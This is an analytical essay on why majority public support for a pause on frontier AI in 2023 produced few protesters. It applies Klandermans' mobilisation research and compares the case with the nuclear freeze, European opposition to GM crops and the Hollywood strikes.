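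They found that 74% of the people they surveyed opposed the missiles and 4% went to the demonstration. The national turnout of 550,000 was similar, at a little under 4% of the Dutch population. About one in 18 opponents took part in what was then the country's largest demonstration.

Klandermans and Oegema divided the path from holding an opinion to attending a protest into four steps. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) presents each step as a point where people either continue or drop out.

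1. A person sympathises with the cause.
2. Organisers, or people passing on their message, reach that sympathiser with news of a particular event.
3. The sympathiser wants to go.
4. The sympathiser actually goes, despite work, illness or anything else that gets in the way.

Klandermans uses "consensus mobilisation" for work on the first step and "action mobilisation" for work on the other three. The 2023 polls measured only the first step.

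Dutch opponents of the missiles were more likely to want to go to the demonstration if they thought it would have some effect. It was enough to believe that it would push the Dutch government to oppose the nuclear arms race, even if it didn't stop the missiles. The first signatories of the pause letter reasoned similarly when they signed without expecting a pause.

It also helped to know someone else who was going. Friends, relatives and neighbours had more influence than peace organisations on who intended to take part. Newspaper coverage can make a protest widely known, but personal contacts can also offer practical help, such as a lift. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) likewise describes mobilisation as spreading through personal networks, as people ask others to take part.

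People drop out even when the action is easy. *Micromobilization*, a later study by Oegema and Klandermans, examined a petition against the same missiles. Of the people who had said they would sign, 18.2% changed their minds over the following months, and 14.8% of those who still intended to sign never did. Together these losses removed about 30% of the intending signers. Both groups tended to have weak commitment and little support from the people around them. The petition still collected about 3.75 million signatures, nearly seven for every person who had marched in The Hague.

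### An illustration with American numbers

Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 51% of American adults, about 133 million people, supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. The table shows what would have happened if they had behaved like the Dutch opponents of cruise missiles. It illustrates how the steps multiply and is not an estimate of how many Americans would have protested. The Dutch figures for the first and last steps are measured, while those for the two middle steps are assumptions chosen to fit the measured figures.

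| Step | Dutch public, 1983 | Share passing this step | US adults, if organisers reach 75% | US adults, if organisers reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathise | 74% | 74% (US: 51%) | 133 million | 133 million |
| Hear from organisers | 56% (assumed) | 75% | 99 million | 1.3 million |
| Want to go | 9% (assumed) | 17% | 17 million | 221,000 |
| Go | 4% | 43% | 7.2 million | 96,000 |

If organisers reach three quarters of sympathisers, most of the loss comes at the third step, where five in six decide they don't want to go. If organisers reach only 1%, the second step loses 99 in every 100 and matters far more than any other. This doesn't depend on the assumed figures. In the Netherlands, 5.4% of sympathisers (4 of 74) got through all three later steps, so each step must have kept at least 5.4% of the people who got to it. If organisers reach less than 5.4% of sympathisers, reaching people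 is therefore the narrowest step, provided that the other steps work as they did for the Dutch.

Even the last column ends with 96,000 protesters, far more than came in 2023. Suppose PauseAI's international protest that October drew 400 people in all. At the table's rates for wanting to go and going, organisers would have needed to reach only about 5,500 sympathisers for that turnout, or roughly 40 for each member of PauseAI's early Discord group. So the organisers' tiny reach alone could explain the low turnout of 2023, even if people who supported a pause were as willing to protest as the Dutch had been.

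It could also have come from weak motivation. Millions of people presumably saw news about the pause letter or the protests, but very few looked for a way to join. Crowd size alone can't separate the two explanations without a record of how many people the organisers invited. The best evidence, though rough, is PauseAI's November 2026 rally, which seems to have drawn at most about 5% of that autumn's new sign-ups. That is slightly below the 7% in the table, even though people who sign up to a campaign should be keener than ordinary sympathisers.

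The Netherlands was also an unusually good place to hold a national demonstration. Almost anyone could travel to The Hague and be home by night, while a Californian protesting in Washington needs a plane ticket and probably a hotel. Dutch campaigners had spent years preparing the public. The illustration therefore probably presents the American campaign too favorably.

### What makes people want to go

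Grievances are much more common than protest, so researchers have studied what leads people with grievances to protest. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans review work on people's belief that they can change something, their identification with a group, their anger and their social ties. They caution that most of the evidence is correlational. Feeling effective may lead people to join organisations, for example, but it may also be a result of joining.

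A campaign against frontier AI had particular difficulty getting people to identify as an affected group. Klandermans argues in *How Group Identification Helps to Overcome the Dilemma of Collective Action* that people are more likely to protest the more they feel that a group they identify with is suffering an injustice. Extinction would be an enormous grievance, but it would happen to everybody, so nobody in particular has a reason to feel singled out. Klandermans's encyclopedia article on collective action gives the example of a company announcing a waste incinerator beside a neighbourhood, after which the residents may suddenly start to think of themselves as a group. The data centre planned near Great Torrington seems to have had that effect in Devon, but a training run does not affect any one neighbourhood in particular.

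To be angry, people need somebody to blame, and the labs were obvious candidates. But in 2023 they also made a free product that many people enjoyed, and several of their leaders had signed the CAIS statement. A person who sees a company behaving unfairly is easier to recruit than one who thinks everybody, including the company, faces the same danger. One study of immigrants found that those who were cynical about politics and felt unfairly treated were the most active, while those who were equally cynical but felt fairly treated were the least active. By this logic, distrust of politicians would have helped a campaign only among people who also had a sense of injustice.

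Expectations about turnout can also be self-fulfilling. If people think only a handful will come, they see little point in going, so only a handful come. Reports of two people outside Google DeepMind and five outside Microsoft publicized the campaign but also showed how small it was. Groups sometimes overcome this problem because a few committed people keep turning up despite pessimism about their chances. Researchers call this the paradox of persistent participation, and PauseAI is a fair example of it.

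Free time also affects who takes part. Among volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 drive to register Black voters in Mississippi, 22% had full-time jobs, fewer than 10% were married and 2% were parents. Students are the usual recruits for this reason, but in 2023 the youngest adults supported a pause the least. People over 65 supported it the most, and many were retired, but a campaign that began among programmers on Discord was badly placed to reach them.

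### Organisations that can deliver people

Organisers can reach sympathisers by building a new network or by persuading an existing organisation to let them use its network. Klandermans thinks using an existing network is easier, because a church or union already knows its members and how to contact them. But its leaders may refuse, or use the campaign for their own purposes. A new network takes far more work to build but is more reliable once it exists.

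The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 used existing church networks to build the mass base that earlier civil rights organisations had lacked. Local ministers turned regular church meetings into mass meetings, where people joined committees, gave money and heard news that local broadcasters refused to carry. Sociologists call this bloc recruitment because whole groups join together. The protests of 15 February 2003 against war in Iraq also relied on a wide range of movement organisations, parties and associations (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010).

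In the 2023 polls, support for a pause was high among Americans with postgraduate degrees. This should have made protest more likely, since people with more education tend to protest more, probably because they belong to more of the networks through which campaigns recruit. But no large organisation they belonged to had adopted the cause.

### Three campaigns compared

The nuclear freeze, European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops and the Hollywood strikes all turned discontent into pressure, in quite different ways.

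| Campaign | Grievance | Existing organisation | Target and request | People involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear freeze, 1982 | Fear of nuclear war | Churches, peace groups, town meetings | Voters and Congress: back a freeze by both superpowers | About 1 million at one rally | Referendum victories, but no freeze |
| GM crops in Europe, 1996–1999 | Unfamiliar food with no clear benefit to shoppers | Environmental, consumer, religious and farmers' groups | Supermarkets and governments: stop selling or approving GM products | Mostly small protests | A moratorium in practice |
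| Hollywood strikes, 2023 | Pay, and the use of AI at work | Two unions | Studios: sign a better contract | About 11,500 writers and a union of 160,000 performers | Contracts with limits on AI |
| Frontier AI, 2023 | A possible future catastrophe | New groups with few members | Labs and governments: stop training more powerful models | Two and five at the protests with known headcounts | A summit, but no pause |

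The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest match in subject and in the kind of opinion behind it. Campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls in 1982 generally found that about seven in ten Americans agreed, and on 12 June about a million people rallied in New York. They were less than 1% of the adults who supported a freeze, but the campaign was widely recognised as a mass movement. The same share of the people who supported an AI pause in 2023 would be about 1.1 million. That is a much more cautious benchmark than the 7.2 million in the Dutch illustration, and it better suits a country the size of the United States.

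The freeze also gave people something to do locally. Supporters brought it before town meetings, and in November 1982 voters approved it in eight of the nine states that held statewide referendums. These votes couldn't bind the Soviet government or even the US government, but local volunteers could win them, and each win gave the next group a reason to try. An AI campaign could have used the same approach, but it would have had more trouble inspiring the same fear, since AI had caused nothing comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima.

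The European campaign against GM crops is the best evidence that a campaign can win without huge crowds. In the mid-1980s most Europeans barely knew what the technology was. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several events helped, including the scare over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though neither was logically connected to GM food. Small groups won press coverage with stunts such as occupying the offices of the biotechnology company Monsanto dressed as superheroes. Demonstrations of tens of thousands of people don't seem to have played a part.

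The campaigners had two vulnerable targets, supermarkets and national governments. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost, and the major chains did so between 1998 and 1999. National governments could refuse approval on their own, and they often included Green parties or other allies of the campaigners. In June 1999, five of them blocked new approvals across the European Union. Monsanto's $5 million advertising campaign in Europe in 1998 didn't prevent either outcome.

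Consumers had less leverage over frontier AI than over GM food. A shopper lost nothing by avoiding GM tomatoes, but many users would have missed ChatGPT, and the labs' investors cared more about future models than about current subscriptions. A pause on new models would have left existing ones in place, so users should have had less to lose than it might have seemed. The campaign also had few political allies. Some politicians took the risk of extinction seriously, but those who feared falling behind China could see that risk as a reason to hurry. A country's ban on GM crops was useful to its citizens even if the rest of the world planted them. Halting frontier AI in a single country would have achieved less, although the United States had unusual leverage because so many leading labs were there.

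The Hollywood strikes showed that AI could mobilise large numbers of people in 2023. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA in July. Both wanted better pay, especially from streaming, as well as rules on AI. Writers feared that studios would give them machine-written drafts to fix, and actors feared that studios would scan them once and reuse their likenesses. These harms would affect a specific group of workers, whose known employers could sign a contract to prevent them.

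The unions had also solved Olson's collective action problem before the strikes began. They had membership lists, meetings and strike rules, and they could discipline members who broke the rules. An actor who disagreed with the strike couldn't easily keep filming, so SAG-AFTRA's membership of 160,000 doesn't measure how many people chose to take part. Some members also worked under contracts that the strike didn't affect.

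The writers' contract stopped studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and the actors' contract required consent and payment for digital replicas. Neither would have prevented OpenAI from training a model ten times larger. The strikes show that people would act over AI when it threatened their work and they had a union, but they are not direct evidence that people would act over frontier development. At most, the strikes gave a pause campaign some possible allies.

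All three cases are well known because they achieved something. Historians rarely write about the many other causes that had majority support but never produced a movement. The comparison can therefore show what helped, but not how often campaigns with the same advantages fail.

### Two readings of the 2023 polls

Researchers drew opposite lessons for campaigners from much the same public opinion. Rethink Priorities warned in April that extreme stances might have "little mass appeal". The Sentience Institute concluded from its AIMS survey that the public might be more open to disruptive measures than commonly assumed. It cited majority support for bans on the most advanced AI, and the 71% who supported public campaigns to slow AI development.

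The disagreement is partly about what counts as extreme. In Rethink's own poll, twice as many people supported a pause as opposed it, and supporters outnumbered opponents in every subgroup it examined, so it would be odd to call a pause extreme. Rethink's warning makes more sense for a campaign to end all AI research or one that denied AI's benefits, because Rethink's respondents expected more good than harm from AI. Read this way, the warning is compatible with most of the Sentience Institute's findings.

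The 71% support for campaigns to slow AI is weaker evidence of willingness to participate than it seems. Approving of a campaign takes no effort, and people who want it to succeed may still leave the work to others. The same survey found that 53% supported campaigns against the exploitation of AIs themselves, a cause few Americans had probably thought much about. Some respondents were probably just well disposed towards campaigns in general. The 18-point gap suggests that slowing AI had additional appeal, but it doesn't show how many people would have joined in.

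Rethink's warning has a similar gap, because it inferred mass appeal from what the average person thought, and movements don't recruit average people. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans (2023) write in *Dynamics of Demand* that participants are usually a small proportion of those who care about an issue, and that this isn't necessarily a weakness. A movement needs many sympathisers to draw on, and a mildly favourable public that is mostly thinking about other things can provide them, as long as some people in it care a great deal.

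There is some evidence that the people easiest to motivate tended to be on the campaign's side. In Rethink's poll, support for a pause was higher among people who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it or thought extinction within fifty years more likely. The optimists who opposed a pause had little need to organise because the labs were already doing what they wanted.

The Sentience Institute was probably right that a bold demand wouldn't have driven most people away, and Rethink was right that most people had no strong wish to fight for one. Neither measured whether respondents would give an email address to a local group, or how many would come when that group later wrote to them, which would have been the most useful information for a campaign.

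### The argument over going to the public

People who worked on AI safety disagreed in 2023 about whether to seek a mass following. Holly Elmore, who organised protests in San Francisco and later led PauseAI US, was among the most forceful advocates of seeking one. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that September, Elmore argued that the field had put nearly all its effort into persuading insiders and had neglected the public, even though polls already showed sympathy. Elmore also argued that outside pressure could give more leverage to people negotiating inside, and that anyone could understand "pause" without a technical education.

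The research on participation supports much of this. Many people were sympathetic but few had contact with organisers, and extra organising should produce the most under those conditions. The research also suggests why a field full of experts might have underrated the approach. People who identify with both sides of a dispute come under what van Stekelenburg and Klandermans call cross-pressure, and many safety researchers worked at the labs, had friends there or hoped to influence them. They may have had good strategic reasons not to protest outside the labs, but protesting would have been uncomfortable for them regardless.

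Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the same debate that a successful campaign for a pause would probably backfire. She thought a pause would hold up safety research, which needs capable models to study, and could push development towards less careful places. If she is right, more public support for a pause would only add to the harm. Someone who accepted this objection to a pause could still favour a public campaign for licensing or safety tests.

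The strongest argument against public campaigning is that it could have destroyed the bipartisan support shown in the polls. In 2023 Republicans and Democrats supported a pause in similar numbers, partly because no party had claimed the issue. A noisy movement attracts allies from one side, then opponents from the other, and voters start to take their opinion from their party. A proposal to study the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles, listed in the grants database Grantome, states that support for an initially popular issue may fall as the issue becomes politicised, and that activists cannot control public opinion. This is a premise of the research, not a finding, but American climate politics makes it somewhat plausible.

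If a campaign had made AI safety a partisan cause, the damage would also have been hard to undo, whereas experts who kept quiet in 2023 could still have gone to the public a year later. Crowds simplify messages, so a careful argument about models more powerful than GPT-4 might have reached Congress as a demand to ban chatbots, and officials who had listened to scientists might have stopped returning their calls. Insiders could also point to results, since the CAIS statement had probably helped bring about the Bletchley summit.

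But the summit produced no pause, and politicians had little reason to impose one while so few voters ranked AI among their priorities. Staying quiet also couldn't keep AI out of party politics indefinitely. By 2026 the parties had diverged over the pace of AI, at a time when data centres, jobs and President Trump's policies gave people many other reasons to take sides. The risk of polarisation was a better reason to recruit churches and conservative groups early, before the issue became associated with one party, than to avoid recruiting anyone.
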